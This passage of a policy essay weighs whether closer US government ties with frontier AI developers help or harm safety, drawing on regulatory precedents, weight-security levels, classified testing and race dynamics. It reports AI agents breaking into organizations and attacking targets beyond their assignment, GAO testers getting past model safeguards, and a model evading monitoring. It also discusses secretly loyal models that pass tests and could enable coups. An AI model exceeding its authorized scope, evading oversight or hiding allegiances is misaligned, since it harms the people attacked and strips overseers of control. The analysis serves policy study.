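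When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the region from Space Imaging, whose satellite took the sharpest commercial pictures available. The deal cost about $2 million a month and kept the images from journalists and aid groups. Space Imaging was free to refuse it. The government could instead have restricted the images with an order under the company's licence, but it found paying easier, since news organizations would probably have sued over an order.

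Licences also limited how sharp the images could be, and officials loosened these limits as foreign suppliers improved. In 2014 the Commerce Department let American companies sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres instead of 50. For images of Israel, the link to foreign supply is written into law. A 1996 act forbids American companies to sell images of the country that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. For years this meant a limit of two metres, but in 2020 officials lowered it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling much sharper images.

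New licensing rules that year applied the same idea everywhere. A company faces only minimal conditions and is exempt from shutter control if its images are substantially the same as those available from foreign suppliers. The government can temporarily place extra limits on a company whose capability no one else offers.

Satellite imaging companies still depended on security agencies after the US government loosened their licences, because those agencies were their largest customers. When the government cut its support for GeoEye in 2012, the company agreed to merge with its main rival. The government also controls who can see the images it has bought. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to a programme through which it shared images from the American company Maxar.

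A rule based on foreign availability would be much harder to write for AI models than for satellites, because officials can compare satellites by resolution but no single number measures what a model can do. Anthropic and the government already disagreed about whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Frontier developers also have far more private customers than the imaging companies had, so they should find it easier to refuse a government contract.

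### RAND's study of security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, examines how well regulators do their job and how to get AI developers to protect their systems from theft and misuse. It draws on a comparison of existing American rules, a literature review, and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

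The study counts seven sets of rules but lists eight. Its detailed comparison omits the programme for cloud services.

| Rules | What they protect | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical plants | Department of Homeland Security, until its authority expired in 2023 |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electricity grid | An industry body and the federal energy regulator |
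| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | The NRC |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | A Pentagon security agency |
| Defence contract cybersecurity clause | Other sensitive defence information | The Pentagon |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | The federal government |
| HIPAA | Patients' health records | The health department |
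| Payment card standard | Card data | An industry council |

Mitch and colleagues find that effective rules need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. Rules tend to fail when one of these is weak. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress provided for penalties in 2005. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while its caseload grew. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and in 2019 auditors found companies without basic protections. The White House Accord may have a similar weakness, since it apparently lets developers set their own minimum standards.

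The study also recommends matching the burden to a company's risk and size, and consulting those affected. Regulators mostly use penalties as a last resort, after giving a company time to fix the problem. Detailed instructions are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking, whereas flexible goals suit varied companies but require inspectors with good judgement. For AI, the study sets out four options:

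- **Mandatory standards.** Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power to inspect high-risk developers, penalize them and suspend their operations.
- **Authorization for federal use.** Developers would have to meet security standards before selling to federal agencies.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would set up a consortium to certify its members after outside assessors had audited them.
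- **Voluntary cooperation.** Government would share intelligence, help to vet staff and test companies' defences.

Mitch and colleagues expect mandatory standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They do not recommend one approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI is. They also lacked the data to say which existing rules produce the best security. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

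The study does not examine whether rules draw companies into national security strategy, but its cases are relevant. Hospitals and card processors have followed binding security rules for years without becoming instruments of foreign policy, perhaps because intelligence agencies have little use for what they offer. Defence contractors are much closer to the state, but they chose to sell to it. They also illustrate a risk in the option of authorization for federal use, which would make the government both the customer and the judge of the product. HIPAA covers over a million health organizations, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. The study presents this as a chance to tailor the rules, but rules tailored to a few companies also give officials more room to single out one of them.

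### Four recurring variables

The table sets out four conditions that seem to affect how much independence companies keep.

| Technology | Is the regulator also a customer or promoter? | Is information secret by default? | Are there foreign competitors? | Do courts review decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, until 1975 | Yes, for much of the technology | Few at first | Yes, with a major defeat for the AEC in 1971 |
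| Encryption | The NSA advised on licences and wanted access | Only the Clipper design | Many by the late 1990s | Yes, but slowly |
| Telephone networks | Largely separate | Yes, for intelligence orders | Few | Yes, but in secret for intelligence orders |
| Satellite images | Commerce licenses, security agencies advise and buy | Partly | More over time | Hardly tested |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters by itself. Encryption companies, for instance, gained foreign competitors and a favourable court ruling in the same decade.

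When one agency is both regulator and customer, either the companies or the public can be harmed. The NSA's role in encryption licensing put pressure on companies, while the AEC was lenient with companies because it wanted reactors. Under Trump's June order, the NSA decides which AI models count as covered. It may also want to use those models, which resembles its position in the encryption dispute, though the AI reviews are voluntary. Some current bills are modelled on nuclear law, and the AEC's history is a reason to copy the version from after 1974.

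Secrecy hid a safety problem at the Atomic Energy Commission and Yahoo's refusal. Hiding either kind of information would matter for AI, where the benchmark under the June order is classified. But nuclear secrecy began inside a government project, while much AI research is already public. A "born secret" rule for AI would therefore restrict people who had never worked for the government or seen its secrets.

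Foreign competition helped encryption and satellite companies win looser controls. It did not make nuclear power safer, because the Atomic Energy Commission hurried mainly out of fear of the Soviet Union. Competition from China could give American AI developers a good argument against restrictions on their sales, and it could also weaken safety rules. It could increase government control if officials decide that a capable model is too valuable to let a rival copy. Officials had less reason to worry about copying with encryption, since the methods were widely known.

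In 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had interpreted its environmental duties far too narrowly. The commission's new chairman accepted the ruling and told the industry not to expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Courts can therefore make a regulator more independent of industry, as well as protect companies from officials. But they are often too slow for AI. Bernstein waited five years for the encryption rules to change, while the Commerce Department's export order on Fable 5 began and ended within 18 days.

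## How government integration can make AI development safer

A government has knowledge and powers that could make frontier AI safer and that no company can buy. Its intelligence agencies know who is trying to steal models, its nuclear laboratories know how a bomb works, and its diplomats can make agreements with China. It can also let competitors slow down together without breaking competition law. Developers may be able to get most of this by cooperating with the government on particular tasks while still making their own decisions, so the safety case for integration rests on what they can't get that way.

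### Protecting model weights

A stolen model runs without its developer's filters or monitoring. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products, access controls |
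| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight limits on access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight independent layers |

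RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so the levels are informed estimates.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of detailed requirements for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also assumes that the typical developer is close to automating AI research, so its best model does much of its work inside the company. Such a model is easier to isolate than one that serves the public, which has to be reachable from the internet. The draft requires at least two cleared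 people in any secure area and limits connections out of the weight store to speeds too slow for copying the weights. These barriers would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out.

Companies can do much of the security work themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that developers could reach security level 3 (SL3) in about a year and SL4 in two or three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

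According to Gekker and colleagues, SL5 requires several things from the state:

- **Threat intelligence.** Government agencies see attacks that never become public.
- **Counterintelligence.** They can detect foreign attempts to infiltrate a company and respond to them.
- **Vetting.** Government investigators can examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to them can be a crime. A normal commercial check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs.
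- **Secure sites.** The state can run facilities under classified protection.

Vetting matters because insiders have already stolen AI secrets. American prosecutors won a conviction against a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. The SL5 draft includes a private version of the government's clearance form, but Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether the government has to be involved.

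The main objection to clearances is that an official who can refuse one can influence whom a developer employs, and could use this power against a critic or a foreign researcher. Gekker and colleagues mention a narrower option, in which the state runs selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. The company gives up little independence if it receives the results and makes the hiring decision itself. Using government sites is a bigger step, because a developer that trains its best model on state property will find it hard to refuse government requests. SL4 therefore needs no special relationship with the state, and SL5 needs close cooperation but not necessarily integration.

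Protecting weights doesn't stop a rival from obtaining algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. A later RAND study finds that these insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads. A rival that learns the methods and has enough chips can train its own model.

### Testing with secret knowledge

If a developer asks its model how to build a nuclear weapon, it may not be able to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, can check the answer. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy,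 and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a filter that labels conversations automatically. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' chats, so they tested the filter on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

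These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. If there were about 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless, and the true rate of false alarms could be nearly 4% even with a perfect score on those 80. That matters because almost all real questions about nuclear subjects are harmless. When Anthropic ran the filter on some of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, corrected these mistakes. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

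Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that the filter has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model might still piece together something dangerous from public sources, and only a tester who knows the secrets could recognize it. But she is right that the filter's value depends on how real the danger is, and Anthropic's figures measure the filter's performance, not what Claude could reveal about weapons.

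Other government tests have depended more on skill and access than on secrets. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before and after release, some of them by using hidden instructions, a publicly known technique. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. An ordinary customer could not have run this test, but a tester with no intelligence role could have if OpenAI had given it the same access.

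Test questions can also stay private without being classified. CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI on a 600-question chemistry test that developers have not seen. Scale ran it on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

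In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without the developers' cooperation. They posed as ordinary users and asked for help with a terrorist attack. All four models refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the testers got past the safeguards each time. Each model produced a plan in under 12 hours, and outside experts judged the results workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. With one trial per model and no reported comparison with people using only a search engine, the study can't show how much the models helped. But it shows that a government can find serious weaknesses while staying independent of the companies.

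The case for government testing depends on the government being able and willing to do it. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has also stopped publishing its results, reportedly on the administration's instructions (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

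Working closely with one government can also mean that fewer outside organizations test a model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to give UK AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving any organization outside the United States access to it for testing. If the worry is theft or misuse, it is odd to cut off a trusted ally's laboratory, and the world lost a check by one of its better-funded testers.

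### Responding to incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that had taken place on 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, according to its technical report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Those tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest break-in three months or more after it happened.

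Governments did little at the time. The White House finalized its voluntary tests of hacking ability in early August, weeks after the breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the June order's 60-day deadline for the benchmark fell on 1 August, so the timing probably had more to do with the deadline than with the breaches. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI kept a low profile as the companies made their disclosures. The EU's questions and the Super Intelligence Force's warning about delayed notification came in October.

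In July, between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery, a government agency in touch with every frontier developer could have asked each of them to check its agents' activity, and could have warned other likely targets. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among their priorities for AI security, and incident response plans third in value relative to cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for AI emergencies because it already coordinates with the agencies responsible for power, water and other critical services.

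To be useful, a law that requires AI developers to report incidents quickly would also have to require them to monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported late mainly because it took a week to notice what its agents had done. A duty to report quickly would not have been enough, because a reporting deadline usually starts only when a company knows about the incident.

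Companies object that a report can expose them to lawsuits, help their competitors or give officials something to use against them, and this fear may lead them to investigate less thoroughly. The law could limit how officials use reports while still letting them act against a company that hides an incident. None of this requires integration. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract in July, and Anthropic had just promised staff and computing power for joint testing with the government, but neither tie produced an early public warning.

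A security agency might not be the best place to send every report. In one recent case, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip matters to the police and to anyone it implicated, but an intelligence service has little reason to look for such incidents.

### Slowing down together

A developer that slows down alone may just fall behind. If several agree to slow down together, they risk breaking American competition law. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output. It isn't clear that a joint delay in training would count as such an agreement, but the companies' lawyers would have reason to worry.

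The simplest solution is a statute that sets the same limit for everyone. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and they can lobby for it together. Without a statute, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement, though this doesn't stop private lawsuits.

The President could also use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But section 708 requires a finding of a threat to national defence, so the government would have to justify a slowdown arranged this way on strategic grounds from the start. The slowdown would also depend on the same Act that Hegseth threatened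 to use against Anthropic.

Limits on AI development that include China require a government, because a company can't negotiate a treaty. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

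*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how other states could check such limits. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's rules, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would audit a random sample. An auditor could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work. The chip supply chain makes this easier because, at many steps, only one to three companies can make what is needed. By comparison, the dual-use goods under international nuclear export rules each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

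The scheme works only while frontier training needs huge concentrations of advanced chips. According to the proposal, better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. China would also have to accept chip limits under a system that grew out of American export controls, and it has good reason to make its own chips instead. Building such a system could take decades, as the nuclear regime did.

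No company could arrange a negotiated limit on AI training without a state, which makes such a limit the most important benefit that state involvement could bring. It needs relatively little integration, because a government can negotiate the limit and then apply it through a published law, with the same inspections for every developer. The state would gain some control over when developers train, partly for strategic reasons, but it would need no say over their customers or military work.

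Integration also wouldn't make a government willing to slow AI development. An administration set on outpacing China could use its closer control of developers to speed them up.

### The case for strategic assets

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the leading developers are more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies. He points out that publishing safety tests does nothing to stop a spy. He would leave low-risk models unregulated but require government-audited data centres and federal vetting of staff for the riskiest. Although Arnold is a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, he would have the state treat both these models and the methods for building them as secrets.

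The argument is strongest when it combines the mechanisms. A slowdown is much less useful if a rival can steal the leading model, and an agreement with China would be fragile if each side expected the other to steal. Competing companies won't pay for enough security because, as Gekker and colleagues argue, the last layers are very expensive and mostly benefit the rest of society. Secure buildings and chips also take years to prepare, so a government that waits for a theft, or for fully automated AI research, will act too late. On this view, the state has to take charge before the need is obvious, and a set of separate small duties won't achieve the same result.

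CSET proposes that agencies share threat intelligence and security advice, and that the national laboratories continue their classified tests. Developers would have to disclose how they manage risks, and whistleblowers would get a secure way to report. The government could do much of this with its existing powers. But CSET agrees with Arnold on the hardest part of the problem, accepting that protecting weights from the most capable states may take a coordinated effort by several agencies.

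Arnold's nuclear comparison also supports the other side. Private companies run most American power reactors. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses secret intelligence to decide what kind of attack they must be able to repel, and the operators hire the armed guards. This arrangement doesn't give the state a say in who buys the electricity. An AI regulator could similarly use intelligence about foreign hackers to set a required security level, and public money could fund measures that no company would pay for itself.

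Specific duties and narrow information-sharing therefore look sufficient for testing and incidents, and probably for security up to SL4. They may not be enough for SL5, where the disagreement is largely about time. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If Gekker and colleagues are right that SL5 takes at least five years even with state support, a programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2031 at the earliest. Integration would have to make the work much faster to meet the earlier target, and neither document gives evidence that it would.

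## How government integration can make AI development less safe

The agencies that can help developers with security and testing also have their own uses for AI. Officials who protect a model from spies may also keep its weaknesses secret, want it to stop refusing requests, or punish its developer for objecting. Closer ties can also alarm rival states and give a few people a great deal of power. Some of these harms have occurred recently, while others are predictions about systems much more capable than today's.

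### An agency that tests a model it wants

An agency that tests a model it is waiting to use has a reason to test less thoroughly or accept a bad result, because failing the model would delay the agency's own work. A tester that doesn't plan to use the model lacks this incentive. The agency may also ask for a version that refuses fewer requests, because the safeguards that stop criminals from using the model to attack networks also stop the agency's operators from doing so. Someone then has to protect that version from theft, and anyone who stole it would have fewer safeguards to bypass.

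The NSA is in this position under the June order, and The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar mix of jobs. It must report on AI's risks, but according to iDNES.cz it also coordinates federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

These arrangements show a motive for leniency, but no public case shows the NSA passing a model that it should have failed. If there were one, the evidence would probably be classified. The best precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's lenient treatment of reactor companies before Congress split the agency in 1974.

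Using an AI model gives a government agency good reason to test it for failures that would hurt the agency, but little reason to test it for harms to other people. The Pentagon checks each new version of Claude before installing it, because a model that leaked data or attacked the wrong target would wreck the Pentagon's own operations. But an intelligence service gains little by finding out whether the public version of a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen.

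The conflict can also make an agency too strict. If it values a model's ability to find software flaws, it may want to delay the public release so that the software's owners don't find the flaws first. The delay would leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer, even though it would look like caution.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Outside researchers often find mistakes in safety tests. For example, readers could find weaknesses in the test of Anthropic's nuclear filter because the company published the results. Nobody outside the government can check a score on the classified benchmark this way, so an error in the benchmark could last for years, and the people deciding whether to rely on a model might not know that the model had done badly.

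The Fable 5 dispute had the same problem, since outsiders had to judge the jailbreak mostly from Anthropic's account. Secrecy either kept other developers from learning about a serious weakness that their own models might share, or it protected a bad decision about a minor one from scrutiny.

Even the existence of testing can become sensitive. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the government's voluntary evaluations, the Commerce Department announced it on a web page but soon took the page down, according to The Cairo Review.

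Classified testing also makes it harder for foreign regulators to get test results. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's own results, but it probably can't make the US government share classified ones, so it would have to repeat the tests or do without. The Cairo Review considers classified evaluation especially unwise as models approach recursive self-improvement, when they can improve themselves without people. Any pause at that point would need China's agreement, and China is unlikely to rely on American findings that it can't examine.

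Test questions clearly need to be kept secret from poisoners and from developers who might train their models to do well on them. But that is not a reason for the government to hide a model's overall score or the date on which officials warned its developer. Congressional committees and experts with security clearances could check the material that stays secret, although they may lack the staff.

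Government integration makes secrecy worse mainly when the government stops a company from publishing a finding it would otherwise have published. Companies also keep secrets on their own, and where no law requires publication, a developer can hide a bad result more easily than an agency that has to answer questions from Congress.

### Fear of the wrong punishment

Suppose a developer's staff discover that a new model sometimes evades its monitoring. If officials punish only unsafe conduct, the company usually does best to report the problem early and fix it. But if officials also punish disagreement, they can use the report against the company in a later dispute about something else, so the company has a reason to keep it vague. The company may also drop a safeguard that annoys a powerful customer.

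The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave developers a reason to hide problems with their models, but the public record doesn't show that they have. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins only a month after Commerce had lifted the export controls, while the supply chain designations were still in court. A very frightened company would have kept quiet, unless it expected the break-ins to become public anyway after the attack on Hugging Face. The public record can't settle the question because it doesn't include problems that companies have successfully hidden.

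The Justice Department has since moved closer to the government's AI strategy. It announced its own task force on 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups, and fraudulent individuals or companies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help his department work with Clayton's Super Intelligence Force.

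Prosecuting fraud and theft is ordinary law enforcement, and that may be all the unit does. But its prosecutors are partnered with the body responsible for keeping America ahead, so a company in a dispute with that body will suspect that the dispute affects how the prosecutors treat it.

Favouritism could be even worse for safety than punishment. Engadget lists ways technology companies have tried to please Trump, and notes that they still need his help to win government contracts. An agency might ask fewer questions of a company that had been useful to it, and the company would have no reason to complain or sue.

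Fear of government punishment may make a developer more careful, but it improves safety only when extra care reduces the chance of punishment. Anthropic could not have avoided the supply chain designation by making Claude safer, because the Pentagon objected to two of the company's own restrictions.

### When safety policy looks like a military programme

An essay in The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic, and Amodei in particular, for claiming both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States and its leading laboratories should keep a decisive lead over China. The essay accepts much of the first claim but argues that combining the two is self-defeating. The more dangerous Amodei makes AI sound, the stronger the case for American controls on China becomes, and the more reason Beijing has to regard American developers as part of a national security project. China may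 then bring its own companies closer to the state and treat proposed safety standards as a way to keep it behind.

According to the essay, Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon dispute and the Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. They can also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board, Biden's use of a defence law to impose his reporting duty, and executives who compare AI with nuclear weapons. Many American analysts similarly infer that Chinese developers are effectively nationalized.

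This is evidence of what analysts believe. It doesn't show that any Chinese laboratory has trained a model sooner because of American safety policy, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to hurry anyway. The effect on customers may be easier to observe. The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 shutdown to make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, since Washington can't switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. A measure meant to protect a dangerous ability could therefore push foreign users towards models that their developers can't monitor, or withdraw after someone finds a flaw.

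The standard reply is that a lead buys time for caution. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, whereas a country that is a month ahead cannot. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) draws out the odd implication that speeding up American development now might reduce racing later. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the mental work that people can.)

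The argument that speeding up American AI development leaves more time for safety work fails if the American lead doesn't grow. Suppose the United States speeds up by three months and China responds by speeding up by four. The American lead is then a month shorter, and both countries are developing AI faster. Theft of American AI technology could shorten the lead further.

A government also has to be willing to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Forethought warns that slowing down at the crucial time would be politically harder for a project created to beat China. Trump seems unlikely to slow down, since he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says its development cannot be held back, according to iDNES.cz.

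States can compete without presenting every safety measure as part of the competition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international safety body that might include China. The Cairo Review welcomes the idea but expects little from direct talks beyond narrow understandings on matters such as incidents and terrorist groups. It predicts that Washington will reject any governance arrangement that transfers technology to China, and that Beijing will reject safety measures that serve to contain it. Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed that safety measures are necessary, iDNES.cz reports. The two states can therefore discuss safety while they compete, although accepting specific measures is much harder than agreeing that some are needed.

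### Coups with fewer people

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so enough refusals can stop it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those people. They describe three ways in which a small group might use it to seize power:

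- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a hidden allegiance into a system, which then passes its tests and may build the same allegiance into its successors.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps for itself a system with superhuman skill at such things as strategy, hacking and weapon design.

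Government integration could increase the danger from AI systems with hidden loyalties. Military contracts put AI systems where a disloyal one could do the most harm, and classification reduces the number of people who can look for a hidden allegiance. Early access to new models could also give one part of the executive abilities that Congress, the courts and the press lack.

Davidson and his colleagues are analysing a possible future. Current models can't replace an army, and a plotter would take a huge risk by relying on a model that could, because a system able to seize a country for someone might also be able to keep it for itself. But a state that waited for a clear warning might not get one until the plot was under way.

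Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause for military AI would not permit a coup, because a coup is illegal, but a model that never refuses leaves the person giving the order to decide what is lawful. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) compare the problem to that of soldiers, who should disobey illegal orders. They argue that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. A developer's own refusals could provide part of this check, though developers are not elected.

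The main objection is that private control carries the same danger. Davidson and his colleagues accept this and include the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters. An elected president at least faces courts, a legislature and the next election.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of a frontier developer, who can decide to release a model that people might later use to harm millions. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Moving the decision about an AI model from a chief executive to a president would still leave it with one person. Requiring several independent people to agree would be a better protection.

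### A single national project

The danger would be greatest if one government-led project built all the most capable systems. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would need such a project and would probably have one by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies or be trusted with the decisive military advantage he expected it to bring. The companies might stay private and work for the project much as defence contractors do. He also argued that a healthy American lead would let the project slow down for safety.

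That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The plan called for giving leading AI and cloud companies multiyear contracts and giving their supplies the highest defence priority. It could therefore have deeply integrated the companies with the government without merging them with one another.

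Officials have since adopted the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes. The historian Adam Tooze wrote in a 2026 column for Al Bayan that the White House has also linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the wartime project.

Forethought gives the fullest comparison of one Western project with several. The table sets out its main arguments.

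| Issue | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | The project has no Western competitor to beat | Rules can slow several projects, and competitors have reason to expose each other's faults |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could lengthen the lead | China might pool its own, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan |
| Theft | Thieves have fewer security systems to attack, and the project can spend more on each | One project is a bigger prize, and the government could protect several |
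| Power | Rules could limit the project and make it sell access widely | Competition is harder to abolish than a rule |

The paper concludes that the overall answer is very unclear. It tentatively favors having more than one project, mainly because a single project would concentrate power and the paper finds no convincing plan to prevent that. It also argues that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. A single project could, for example, train and test the basic models but be required to share them with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

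The guess depends on how Forethought ranks the risks. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%, and says many people put it higher. Someone who thought it was 50% might prefer one project, since each additional project is another chance to build something that nobody can control. They might even welcome the bureaucracy that Forethought expects to slow a central project. The guess would also be wrong if the government could properly secure only one project, or could not regulate several.

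Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they count against it. If the first state with superintelligence could defeat even nuclear powers, and governments know this and want above all to survive, then China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres before the project finished. Without good security, China could steal the results and end the American lead, but good security would give China a stronger motive to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

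Winning the AI race against China would also be dangerous. A system that suddenly surpassed every army would have improved too fast for its makers to develop reliable controls, and losing control of it would be as bad as losing to China. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country and end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

The paper gives an example of why a rational state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. Racing then looks safer. But an agreement with inspections that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would make holding back the better choice.

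Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their payoff table illustrates this only if one reads the column player's payoff first. Read that way, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

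Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections would not need to be perfect to create enough trust.

The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. If that value is 12 instead, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint however trustworthy the other state is. The main disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. People who expect to control superintelligence and use it well will choose the higher value. The paper notes that its argument also applies only to a sudden leap in AI. If AI improves gradually, several states may stay roughly level, with none gaining a decisive advantage.

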